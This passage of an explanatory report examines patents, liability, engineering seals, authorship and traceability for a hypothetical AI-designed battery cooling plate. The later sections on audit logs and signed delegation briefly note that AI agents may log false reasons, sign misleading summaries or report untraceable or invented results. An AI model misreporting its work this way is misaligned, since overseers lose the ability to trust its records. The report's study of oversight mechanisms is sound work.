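The remaining option is to grant no patent. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) presents this as a consequence of existing principles, under which the rights in AI output either go to a person with legal capacity or do not arise, leaving the work in the public domain. On the strict reading of conception, US law already allows no patent on version D.

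The benefit of this rule is that anyone, including rivals, could make the plate without a license, and car buyers might pay less for it. The main objection is that companies will respond by keeping designs secret, exaggerating the human role or declining to pay for development. Secrecy is a more serious threat with manufacturing methods than with products like the plate, which competitors can take apart.

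### Does cheap invention still need a patent reward?

Shchetynin and colleagues describe three traditional justifications for intellectual property: people should benefit from their labor, creations express their makers' personalities, and rewards encourage contributions that benefit society. The personality justification offers little support for a patent on something no human conceived, and the labor justification offers only some, if people did the testing. The case for such a patent must rest mostly on encouraging useful work.

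Mukherjee and Chang cite the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson's objection that machines do not need encouragement. This is true, but it only defeats a proposal to reward the machine, because the companies that build, run and test AI systems do respond to money.

Thaler argued in the US courts that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage people to build inventive AI and disclose its output. The Artificial Inventor Project also argues that these patents would encourage companies to bring the inventions to market. Its best example is medicine, where most of the cost comes from testing a drug in patients rather than discovering it. A company that expects rivals to copy a drug as soon as its trials succeed has less reason to run them, whether a chemist or an AI system thought of the molecule.

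The answer may differ for the cooling plate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that finding a good design once cost $500,000 in engineers' time, and testing it cost another $200,000. An AI agent cuts the cost of finding the design to $5,000 but leaves the cost of testing unchanged, so the company needs to earn back $205,000 instead of $700,000. If its head start over copyists is worth $300,000, the company no longer needs a patent to justify the investment, as it once would have.

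If a drug needs $300 million of clinical trials, saving half a million dollars on discovery hardly changes the total cost. The case for protection therefore depends more on the costs that remain after the idea than on who had it. Rewards other than patents are also possible. Drug regulators already protect some new medicines from generic competition for a period, whether or not they are patented, and governments can pay for trials directly.

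The cost of building AI systems belongs in this calculation too, but it is harder to assign to one design. A general-purpose agent may also write software and answer customers' questions, so its developer can recover the investment without patents on cooling plates. A system built only to discover drugs has fewer other sources of income, so its developer has a better argument that patents on the output pay for the system.

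When inventing is cheap, patents also do more harm to everyone else. If five battery companies could each get the same plate from an agent for $5,000, a patent would let the first to file stop the other four from using a design they would soon have found anyway. A company could also have its agents work on thousands of variations and claim the best ones before anyone else needed them. The public would gain little from earlier disclosure and could lose up to 20 years of competition.

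Little data shows how large any of these effects are. The Artificial Inventor Project's summary gives no figures for extra inventions, disclosures or products. Managing IP's *Can AI be named as an inventor in Korea?* reports that the Korean ruling against Thaler expressed doubt that recognizing AI as an inventor would ultimately be beneficial. The available numbers, such as the computing time behind OpenAI's mathematics results, mostly concern the cost of producing ideas with AI, not the cost of testing a battery part or whether a patent would change what a company builds.

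Researchers may not learn much from comparing investment in Germany and the United States either. Companies in each country can sell and patent in the other, so they have reasons to respond to both countries' rules. AI-generated inventions would also be difficult to count while applicants have reasons to describe them as human ones.

The rule against patenting obvious inventions might separate deserving designs from undeserving ones better than an inventorship rule could. An invention is unpatentable if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. If ordinary engineers now use AI agents, a plate that such an agent reliably produces from a simple request is arguably obvious, and should then be unpatentable whether a human or a machine found it first. A plate that took unusual data, months of experiments or a new search method could still qualify for a patent.

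The German court left open whether using AI could prevent a solution from being inventive, but confirmed that the answer depends on what was already known, not on the inventor's thoughts. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest rethinking the imaginary skilled person when AI can exceed human expertise. They note that a standard based on what AI can generate should apply to human inventions too. Such a standard would treat versions A and D fairly, but it would be hard on an engineer who spent a year finding something an agent could have produced in an hour.

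It would also be hard to apply. A court hearing a case in 2032 would have to decide what an ordinary engineer's AI system could have designed on the filing date in 2026. Running a newer model would prove little, and even the original model might produce a different design each time. A competitor could try hundreds of prompts until one produced the plate, then present that prompt as the obvious one to use.

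## Who answers in law for a design they did not conceive?

If the version D plate clogs and a battery catches fire, the company can't escape liability by showing that none of its engineers thought of the channels. The law has long held people responsible for designs they sold, signed or approved, even if they did not conceive them. These rules differ mainly in how much the responsible person must know about the design. A seller need not know anything about it, while an engineer or a scientific author must know a good deal.

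### The company that sells the plate

Product liability law depends least on where a design came from. In the United States it is mostly state law, and many courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the case law by judges, practitioners and scholars. Under its first section, anyone in the business of selling products who sells a defective one is liable for the harm the defect causes to people or property, so a company answers for a design because it sold the product.

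The driver still has to prove a defect. The *Restatement* treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. If the channels clog at their narrowest branches, the driver's expert might show that slightly wider ones would have stayed clear and cooled the cells nearly as well. California and some other states also let a driver argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Neither test depends on who or what designed the plate, so the result is the same for versions A and D.

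This is not quite liability without fault, because asking whether there was a reasonable alternative is close to asking what a careful designer would have done. But the question is still about the plate, so the company gains nothing by replying that its AI agent chose the ratio. How the plate was designed matters more if the driver also sues for negligence. Selling a battery part that no human had studied looks careless, so version D is probably the easiest of the four to challenge as negligent.

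Good records can hurt the company here. The two plates that the engineer rejected in version C could help the company in a patent case, but they may also be the driver's best evidence of a reasonable alternative design, particularly if one of them had wider channels.

The European Union has made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault since 1985. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

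The company in version D is a manufacturer under the directive because it makes the plate. It would still be one if it had outsourced everything, because the definition includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured". The carmaker that built the battery pack into its car is also liable. Nobody at the plate company understood the plate, but this does not excuse the company. A manufacturer has a defense if the general state of scientific and technical knowledge, not just its own staff's knowledge, made the defect impossible to discover.

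The directive also treats missing evidence differently from US patent law, in which gaps in the record tend to protect the owner. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company does not. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the driver has shown that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption, though that may be hard if none of its staff can explain the design.

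The sanction is compensation, with some odd limits. If the fire destroys the car and the garage, the driver can recover for the garage under the directive, but not for the car, because the defective plate came as part of it. The driver would need another legal basis to claim for the car, such as the contract of sale.

The developer of the AI agent may also be a manufacturer, because the directive counts software as a product. But the driver would have to show that the agent itself was defective and caused the fire. Courts have not yet tested whether a claim can extend to a design tool that never becomes part of the car. The company might recover some of its losses from the developer under their contract, but it would have to compensate the driver either way.

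Mukherjee and Chang propose strict or no-fault liability for businesses when nobody can separate what the human did from what the AI system did. For a physical product like the plate, much of this already exists, since the driver never has to separate the two contributions. The proposal would change more where an AI agent causes harm without a defective product, for example by rerouting a shipment badly, and the injured party must currently show that a person was careless.

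Under product liability law, a company is responsible for the product, and the engineer seldom appears in the case. Product liability therefore does not provide a named person who is responsible for each design.

### The contributor who signs the code

Volunteers and company employees write the Linux kernel, the open-source core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Each change must include a "Signed-off-by" line naming the human who submits it. By adding this line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about where the code came from and their right to submit it.

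The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that its license is compatible with the kernel's, add their own sign-off, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug must leave the result for a person to review and may not send anything itself.

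A second document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, says that contributors should understand everything they submit and be able to defend it to reviewers. If they can't, they should not submit it. If they do anyway, the maintainers (the developers in charge of each part of the kernel) may reject it without a detailed review.

The Linux kernel maintainers recently dropped one way of tracking AI use but kept the rule on responsibility. At their 2025 summit, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every change, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting document, released with Linux 7.0, asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted changes.

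The tag did not work well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that it appeared on about 10 percent of 18,533 changes to a recent version, although developers believed that AI use was much more widespread. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the maintainers decided to drop the tag on October 8, 2026. The page on AI assistants no longer has a section about the tag.

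Slashdot's headline is slightly overstated, because the guidelines on tool-generated content still call for disclosure and suggest including the prompts if a few of them produced most of the code. But the episode shows that a rule about who answers for a design can work without reliable information on who designed it, since a maintainer who cannot tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a function still knows whose name is on it.

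Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in the same discussion that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. That week he posted his own set of changes, with the implementation and tests written by Anthropic's Claude Code under his direction. Reviewers found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, and he passed the work to another developer. The reviewers knew whom to tell about the bug without establishing whether Torvalds or Claude had conceived the faulty step. Such contributions are no longer unusual. In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

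Suppose the agent in version D also wrote kernel code for reading the plate's temperature sensor. The agent could not submit the code, and the engineer could not honestly submit it without reading it. If the engineer studied the code for a week until they could explain and defend all of it, the guidelines would seem to allow the submission, even though the engineer had contributed no ideas. Maintainers might still reject it, since they have discretion to refuse tool-generated work.

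The wording of the certificate is an obstacle, however. In the copy reprinted as OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, a contributor must certify one of three things:

- they created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it;
- it is based on earlier work with a suitable open-source license;
- another person who had certified it gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

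An engineer who has only read the agent's code does not clearly fit any of the certificate's three options. The first requires the engineer to have created some of the code, the second requires an earlier licensed work, and the third requires certification by another person, which the agent is not. Some of the conception problem therefore remains, though the kernel's developers do not seem troubled by it. Their guidelines say the certificate's rules have covered many tool-generated contributions, and they ask the submitter to understand the code, not to have invented it. An engineer who rewrote some of the code could sign more easily.

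A kernel contributor who takes "full responsibility" for code that fails may have to fix it, and may lose the maintainers' trust, but will not normally have to compensate anyone. The kernel's license disclaims liability for damages as far as the law allows, and the EU directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a carmaker builds the faulty code into a car, the carmaker is liable to the driver as the manufacturer.

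### The engineer who seals the plans

Engineers face heavier sanctions and stricter rules. US states license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on plans for projects such as bridges and water systems. They may seal only work for which they were in "responsible charge".

*Responsible Charge*, by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), defines the term as "direct control and personal supervision", a definition taken from a model law for the states by NCEES, the national council of licensing boards. The engineer must take an active part in the work from beginning to end, and either make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who do. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design is not enough.

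State rules vary around this core:

- North Carolina's requires "full professional knowledge of and control" over the work, as the state licensing board, NCBELS (2024), explained when it revised the rule. The state's transportation department, NCDOT (2026), tells engineers that they must be able to answer questions about their decisions and must have had the authority to change or reject work as it developed.
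- New Mexico's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, asks whether a licensed engineer has critically examined the work against professional standards.
- The Alabama Administrative Code includes "legal responsibility" for the work in the definition itself.
- In California, the engineer either makes the engineering decisions or "reviews and approves" them, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*.

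None of these rules depends on who had the idea. A senior engineer may seal a bridge design whose cleverest feature came from a junior colleague, provided the senior engineer directed and checked the work.

The rules are written for a human colleague, however. Utah's statute, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, lets engineers seal plans they prepared personally. They may also seal plans prepared by an "employee, subordinate, associate, or drafter" under a licensed engineer's supervision, if they assume responsibility for them. An AI agent is not obviously any of these. The simplest solution is to treat the agent as a tool, so that the engineer who uses it counts as having prepared the plans personally. But this becomes less convincing as the agent makes more of the decisions.

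Regulators have so far taken the tool view. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (November 2024) concluded that the existing rules were adequate. Engineers may use AI software, but they are responsible for any work they seal and should check that the output is complete and accurate. They should not use AI on projects they lack the competence to do. The industry seems to agree, since the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) tells engineering firms that the licensed engineer remains responsible however the firm uses AI.

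### An engineer who barely checked

NSPE's ethics board applied responsible charge to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion on a hypothetical case. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had just retired, so Engineer A used newly released AI software.

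For the report, the AI software wrote a first draft, and Engineer A checked the key facts against journal articles. For the plans, Engineer A gave the AI output only a cursory review and adjusted a few elements to suit the site. The client then found that some dimensions did not line up and that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board did not object to AI itself, which it compared to the computer-aided drafting tools it had approved about 35 years earlier. It held that Engineer A had kept control of the report, but faulted Engineer A for entering the client's information into the software without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that Engineer A had clearly failed on the plans, because AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work and Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge before sealing them.

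In the board's model, an engineer should direct AI as they would an intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, questions the result, and accepts it only after understanding it and finding that it meets professional standards.

The opinion is less clear about disclosure. According to its discussion, AI had shaped the documents so much that Engineer A should have disclosed its use under the rule on giving credit for engineering work. According to its conclusion, Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client unless the contract required it, although openness is good practice. The conclusion presumably prevails, so an engineer can be fully responsible for a design without telling anyone that an AI system produced most of it.

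The intern model fits version B of the cooling plate well. That engineer wrote tight constraints and could be in responsible charge of the plate if they also examined it properly, even though a US court might decide that they never conceived the channels. The model fits version C less well because the engineer gave the system only a goal. Whether that engineer was in responsible charge would depend largely on how thoroughly they tested the chosen design and whether they sent anything back for changes.

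In version D, nobody could properly seal the plate as it stands, and late review might not be enough to change that. Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who studied the finished plate for a month would still have had no part in designing it. California's wording is more permissive because an engineer there can review and approve decisions, but the engineer is also expected to exercise independent control and direction. The safest course would be to reopen the design under an engineer's supervision and treat the agent's plate as a proposal, so that the engineer could change it before anyone relied on it.

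The company probably wouldn't need a seal, because most states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer that employs them. The rule would matter if, say, the plate were going into a large battery installation at a hospital and the authorities required sealed plans. For the plate in the car, the driver has to rely mainly on product liability.

Engineers who seal work they did not control face sanctions personally. Licensing boards can suspend or revoke a license, and NCDOT lists lesser measures in North Carolina, such as restricting an engineer's area of practice, requiring more education or ordering a new examination. A client who suffers a loss may also sue for professional negligence. This personal risk gives engineers a strong reason to refuse designs they don't understand. Product liability can do so only indirectly, because it threatens the company's money.

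It also creates a risk of scapegoating. Mukherjee and Chang warn of moral "crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they hardly controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A company could have one engineer seal forty AI-generated designs a day and blame that engineer for any failure. NSPE's insistence on involvement in the design is partly a protection against this, because it stops engineers from accepting responsibility without control. A rule that required only a signature would be easier to satisfy, but it would not protect engineers in this way and would do little to protect the public.

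### The authors of a paper about the plate

Suppose the company wants to publish the version D plate in a scientific journal. Many medical journals, and a good number in other fields, follow the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its *Recommendations*, an author must do all of the following:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data;
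2. draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

The committee added in 2023 that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position that year. It said that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. It also said that human authors are fully responsible for the parts the tool produced. Conferences have similar rules. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, told authors that they were ultimately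 responsible for their papers and had to disclose their use of language models, or risk rejection without review.

These bodies exclude AI because of what an author must be able to do after publication, when a reader reports an error, whereas the Federal Circuit relied on the meaning of "individual" in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The journals' reason is more satisfying because it identifies a job that somebody has to do and that an AI system cannot yet be held to.

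But accountability is only one of the ICMJE's four criteria. A research director who offered to answer for the whole paper but had contributed nothing to it could not be an author. Editors call listing such a person guest authorship and regard it as a form of misconduct. Authorship rules therefore partly share the problem that inventorship has, because the person who takes responsibility must also have contributed to the work.

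The authorship criteria include a looser version of the conception requirement. The first criterion lists conception as one of several ways to qualify, and a substantial contribution to interpreting data is another. An engineer could run new tests on the agent's plate, work out from the results why the channels resist clogging, revise the agent's draft critically, approve it and agree to be accountable. That engineer would meet all four criteria for the paper without having conceived claim 1 of the patent application. Co-authors also need not have conceived every idea between them, as a strict reading of US patent law requires of joint inventors.

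As version D stands, however, nobody has done any of this. The engineer's standing instruction about coatings is a minor contribution, and no human has interpreted the tests or read the draft. Even if the plate is excellent and the paper correct, a journal that follows the ICMJE criteria would have no eligible author to list. The company could post the paper on its own website under its corporate name, much as OpenAI released its model's mathematics manuscripts without going through a journal.

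The sanctions are mostly professional. A journal may reject the paper, correct it or retract it, and may inform the authors' employer. The consequences become legal mainly when public money is involved. In the United States, federal agencies can bar researchers from funding for fabricating data, and recklessness is enough for a finding of misconduct. An author who published an AI agent's invented test results without checking them could be found reckless, though an honest mistake would not count as misconduct.

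Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organized in October 2025, tried the opposite rule. It required each paper to have an AI system as its first author, with humans as co-authors. The conference was an open experiment in what AI systems could produce, and listing them first was arguably more honest than listing only people. The rule could give an AI system credit, but if a paper turned out to be wrong, only the human co-authors could answer for it.

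## How could AI-originated work be traced to identifiable people?

Under product liability law, the company may have to pay for a battery fire even if nobody establishes who let an AI agent design the version D plate, who should have checked it or who decided to sell it. But an investigator trying to prevent the next fire needs those names, and so does a manager deciding whether an employee was careless.

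Researchers have proposed ways to log what AI systems do, to tie each AI agent to a person or company, and to prove who gave it permission to act. Other proposals would name a responsible person in advance or require people to disclose AI's role. Depending on the method, the work may be traced to the AI system's developer, the company that operates it, the employee who uses it or the person who approves the result.

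### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict what it will do. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either of them. Society would have to stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

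Nobody at the company could have predicted that the agent in version D would choose those channels. But people can examine a design before anyone relies on it, unlike a self-driving car's decision to brake. The company could have tested the plate for as long as it liked, so most of the gap in version D comes from its decision not to examine it. Matthias's argument would be stronger if the plate were too complicated for anyone to evaluate, or if agents produced designs faster than people could check them.

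In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping a system under human control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. "Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

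Tracing can go back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is still responsible because they chose to drink. Likewise, the manager who launched the agent may be responsible for a plate they never saw.

The tracing condition requires more than a complete list of the people involved. Suppose a software specialist understands the agent but reasonably believes that plate safety is someone else's job, while a product manager accepts responsibility for safety but has no way of understanding the agent. The company can name both people, but neither satisfies the condition. Records can help an investigator find them, but can't make up for the understanding that was missing.

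### Recording AI-run research

In an August 2026 survey of AI systems that do science, King lists what a laboratory should record:

- the identity and version of each AI model, and when people used it;
- the important instructions and prompts;
- the papers and databases the system retrieved;
- the programs it wrote and the logs from running them;
- its outputs, along with the alternatives it or its users rejected;
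- any changes that humans made, and how they verified the result.

The amount of detail should depend on what the AI contributed, since correcting spelling matters less than generating the central hypothesis. For physical experiments, King also wants laboratories to record what the system ordered and what happened, because a robot told to dispense 100 microliters may dispense less if there is a blockage. For the cooling plate, this would mean keeping the flow meter's readings as well as the agent's instruction to the pump.

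Extensive logs can still be hard to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which tested whether AI auditors could find errors in the claims of AI research systems, reports a case where the evidence was in the trace but scattered across separate experiments. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording how each result developed from earlier ones, what evidence supports each claim, who or what accepted it, and where a human changed the direction of the work.

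A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory has tried this on real experiments. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that ran an X-ray instrument for more than 50 hours over three sessions to map how tiny particles had arranged themselves. One agent operated the instrument, another analyzed the data and a third chose where to measure next. A single scientist set the goals. The system kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents.

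An AI auditor then searched the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It credited a repeated idea to the message where it first appeared, and linked ideas to later decisions, code changes and results. Two out of three AI verifiers had to agree on each link. Human reviewers and AI models from another company independently labeled samples, since the main auditor could have made consistent mistakes.

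Luthra and colleagues found that about half of all decisions used input from another participant, and 59 to 68 percent of error corrections involved more than one participant. This suggests that an investigator should expect a different set of contributors for each step instead of one author for the whole result. The study also shows that a team can reconstruct much of who did what, at least when one scientist works with a few agents inside a system built to record them.

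The laboratory keeps such a record, so outsiders can check it only if the laboratory shares it or a court orders the laboratory to do so. The record most directly identifies the user. It may also identify the developer's model, but it usually will not show which of the developer's employees trained the model or knew about its weaknesses.

### When the log is incomplete or false

An agent can log a sensible reason while acting on a different one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, raises this problem and adds that a step taken outside the recorded system, such as a manual edit, leaves no entry. If the engineer changed the plate's ratio in a separate drawing program, the log could wrongly show the agent as the source of the final ratio.

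Luthra and colleagues cite a study in which most papers written by leading AI agents reported results that could not be traced to the underlying logs. They also cite work on microscopes in which researchers could not fully recover the reasons for decisions from the instruments' records. Companies therefore need to record the reasons for decisions when they are made, though this does not guarantee that the recorded reasons are true.

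It is best to have something other than the agent make the record, and to compare that record with evidence the agent does not control. For example, a test rig's flow meter and electricity use can help establish whether a test took place, though not why the agent chose it. This is often enough for accountability, because a company mainly needs to know what the agent did, what people could see and who could have stopped it.

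### Tying an agent to a person or company

A log entry that identifies only "agent 7" is of little use if nobody knows who was running that agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an agent's action to its user, its developer and its deployer (the company that makes the agent available). Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Thousands of customers may use copies of the same model, so the model's name alone does not show whose copy produced a particular design.

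*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", in which a service verifies the identity of a person or company, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. Similarly, a license plate lets the authorities find a car's registered owner without displaying the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit.

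An agent's work could be linked to the employee using the agent, a manager who reviews the work, or the company itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company run largely by agents should have at least one human who can answer for each agent. This resembles the tracing condition, but someone can be available to answer for an agent without understanding it.

People can steal identifiers or strip identifying data from a file. Linking every action to a person can also expose whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. These risks are smaller inside a company, which already knows who its employees are, than on the open internet.

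*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only about 22 percent of organizations have taken the first step of giving agents their own identities. About 46 percent run them on shared keys, a sort of password that several agents or programs use. If five teams share a key, the log may show that the company's software ordered a test but not which team's agent ordered it.

### Signed permission to act

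An identifier can show whose agent acted, but not whether that person allowed the action. Engineers use digital signatures to show permission. A person signs a file with a secret key, and others use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Their system uses three digital documents, called tokens:

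1. An ID token identifies the user. The login provider signs it after checking who the user is.
2. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits.
3. A delegation token, signed by the user, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long.

A testing company could check all three before accepting a request from the plate company's agent. It could then see, for example, that a particular employee had authorized the agent to order tests but not to spend more than $20,000. The login provider could also track which services the agent used, a privacy risk that South and colleagues acknowledge.

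An AI agent and its user should have separate identities. Agents often log in as their user, so their actions look like the user's own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that identify both. Otherwise, someone reading the log might think an engineer ordered a test at 3 a.m. when the agent ordered it while the engineer was asleep.

The chain is harder to follow when agents delegate to other agents. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to a second, which calls an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. *SARC* (2026) proposes that each log entry record the person who began the chain, the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool it used and the authority it had.

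*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a single file that links a human's permission to the actions of AI agents. The file starts with the human who gave permission and the scope of that permission, including its purpose in plain language and the tools the agent may use. Each agent that passes on the work adds an entry with the time and a summary of the action. Every new signature covers all the earlier entries, so altering one breaks the signatures from that point on. Anyone with the public key and the session's identifier can check the file without contacting the company that made it.

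In the first version of this system, the same key signs every entry, so the signatures cannot independently prove which agent took each step. Dalugoda also acknowledges that an agent can sign a misleading summary. The signature would show that nobody had changed the summary after it was signed, but not whether it was accurate.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a way to trace work that passes between companies. The software running the agent, rather than the agent itself, signs a fingerprint of each output. When one company's agent gives work to another's, both companies sign the handover, so a hacker who stole only the second company's key could not fake an order from the first. In one test, these records added about 42 milliseconds to tasks that otherwise took about 771 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious objection.

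This method leads to a company, which would still need its own records to find the employee in charge. The approach in *Provable Authority* (2026) would help by checking an agent's authority against the same register the company uses for its human staff.

None of this is yet a common standard. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing several steps of delegation back to a human in a way that every service along the chain can check. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on how to link agents' actions to human authorization and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The proposed project would start with agents inside companies and leave out unknown agents from elsewhere. NIST received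 more than 600 formal responses and was planning a demonstration, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk.

### Naming someone in advance

After an accident, everyone involved may honestly believe that checking the plate was somebody else's job. King proposes that institutions prepare a "responsibility map" before they use an autonomous scientific system. The map would name the people who may authorize each kind of experiment, monitor the work, suspend the system, verify the conclusions, investigate failures and report incidents. It would also state who is legally and ethically accountable.

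For each design project, a company could map which named people have authority over what, and require one of them to approve each release. The company would write the map, the named people would sign it, and an auditor, insurer or regulator could check that they actually had the authority it gave them. The approver could then be identified even if the AI agent's logs were poor. The Linux kernel already has a similar sign-off rule for code.

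The danger is that the company will name someone who has little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which introduced the term that Mukherjee and Chang use for such scapegoats. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and received much of the blame, although the panel's design had helped to mislead them.

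The head of product safety at the plate company could be in the same position. If the agent writes a two-page summary that leaves out a failed test, and the company expects a decision within ten minutes, a signature is little evidence of a careful review. King warns that a nominal approver can create an illusion of accountability, and says a reviewer needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene.

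A good record can protect the approver by showing what the company gave them to read, how many other designs they had to approve that day and whether anyone had overruled them before. If the workload made a proper review impossible, the tracing should continue to whoever set it. That is less likely if the map of responsibility names only the final approver, so the map should also name the people who decide how much time and money reviewers get.

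Responsibility may also be spread across many people. The developer may have known that its model handled clogging badly, the research director may have skipped a warning in the manual, and a technician may have used unusually clean coolant in the tests. King would assign responsibility according to each party's control over the action, knowledge of the risk, ability to prevent the harm and formal duties. This is more useful than dividing the blame into percentages, because several people can each be fully responsible for a different failure. But if everyone made a small and reasonable mistake, perhaps nobody deserves much blame, and the company will still have to pay for the damage.

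Mukherjee and Chang are more skeptical and would stop tracing contributions that cannot be separated. But their rule applies only where a contribution's origin remains unclear "after reasonable provenance practices", so even they expect people to keep records first. Finding the approver is also easier than finding the source of an idea, because a design may emerge gradually from two hundred messages, but somebody usually approves its release on a particular day.

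### Disclosing what AI did

The records so far can stay inside a company. A disclosure duty would require authors or patent applicants to tell outsiders about AI's role.

For scientific papers, King suggests a statement that names the AI system and its version and describes what it did, such as forming the hypothesis, designing the experiment or analyzing the data. Such a statement is more informative than saying that the authors "used AI", which might mean anything from correcting grammar to running the whole project. The AI would have a permanent identity that other researchers could cite, but it would not be an author, and human guarantors would remain accountable for the paper.

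*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes treating exchanges with AI as part of the research record, like data or code. On this view, a paper's legitimacy depends on how its authors used AI, documented that use and took responsibility for it, so there is less need to argue about whether the AI was an author or a tool.

A patent applicant could state whether each important claim limitation came from a named person, an AI system, or an exchange between the two in which nobody could separate their contributions. A general statement would not be enough, because inventorship depends on the claims. For the version D plate, the company would attribute the channels and the ratio to the agent, and the coating to the engineer's standing instruction.

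The USPTO has no such form. Its existing duty of candor covers information that matters to whether an invention is patentable. It binds the named inventors, the patent attorneys and others substantively involved in preparing the application. A new disclosure duty could bind the same people, but it might not cover the manager who launched the agent or the developer who built it.

Examiners and journal editors could rarely check a disclosure on their own. But they could ask for the logs behind it, perhaps in a random sample of applications and papers, and penalize false statements.

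People may not comply with a duty to disclose AI's role in a design. Linux developers largely ignored a tag that asked them to disclose AI assistance, even though they would not have lost any legal rights by doing so. A patent applicant could lose the patent by disclosing honestly, so the duty would work better alongside a rule that gave some protection to designs that no human conceived.

Companies can also reasonably object that their prompts contain secrets. The log for the plate might include battery test data, a customer's plans and thirty-nine other designs that the company still hopes to use. *Inspectable AI for Science* recommends controlled disclosure, which reveals different parts of the record to different people. A company could publish a short statement and a digital fingerprint of the full log, and show the log itself only to an auditor or a court. The fingerprint would prove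 that the company had not changed the log since publishing the fingerprint, but not that the log was complete or accurate to begin with.

### Version D with a complete record

Suppose the company had used all these methods from the beginning. The table follows the version D plate from the engineer's old instruction to its release.

| Stage | What the record contains | Whom it leads to |
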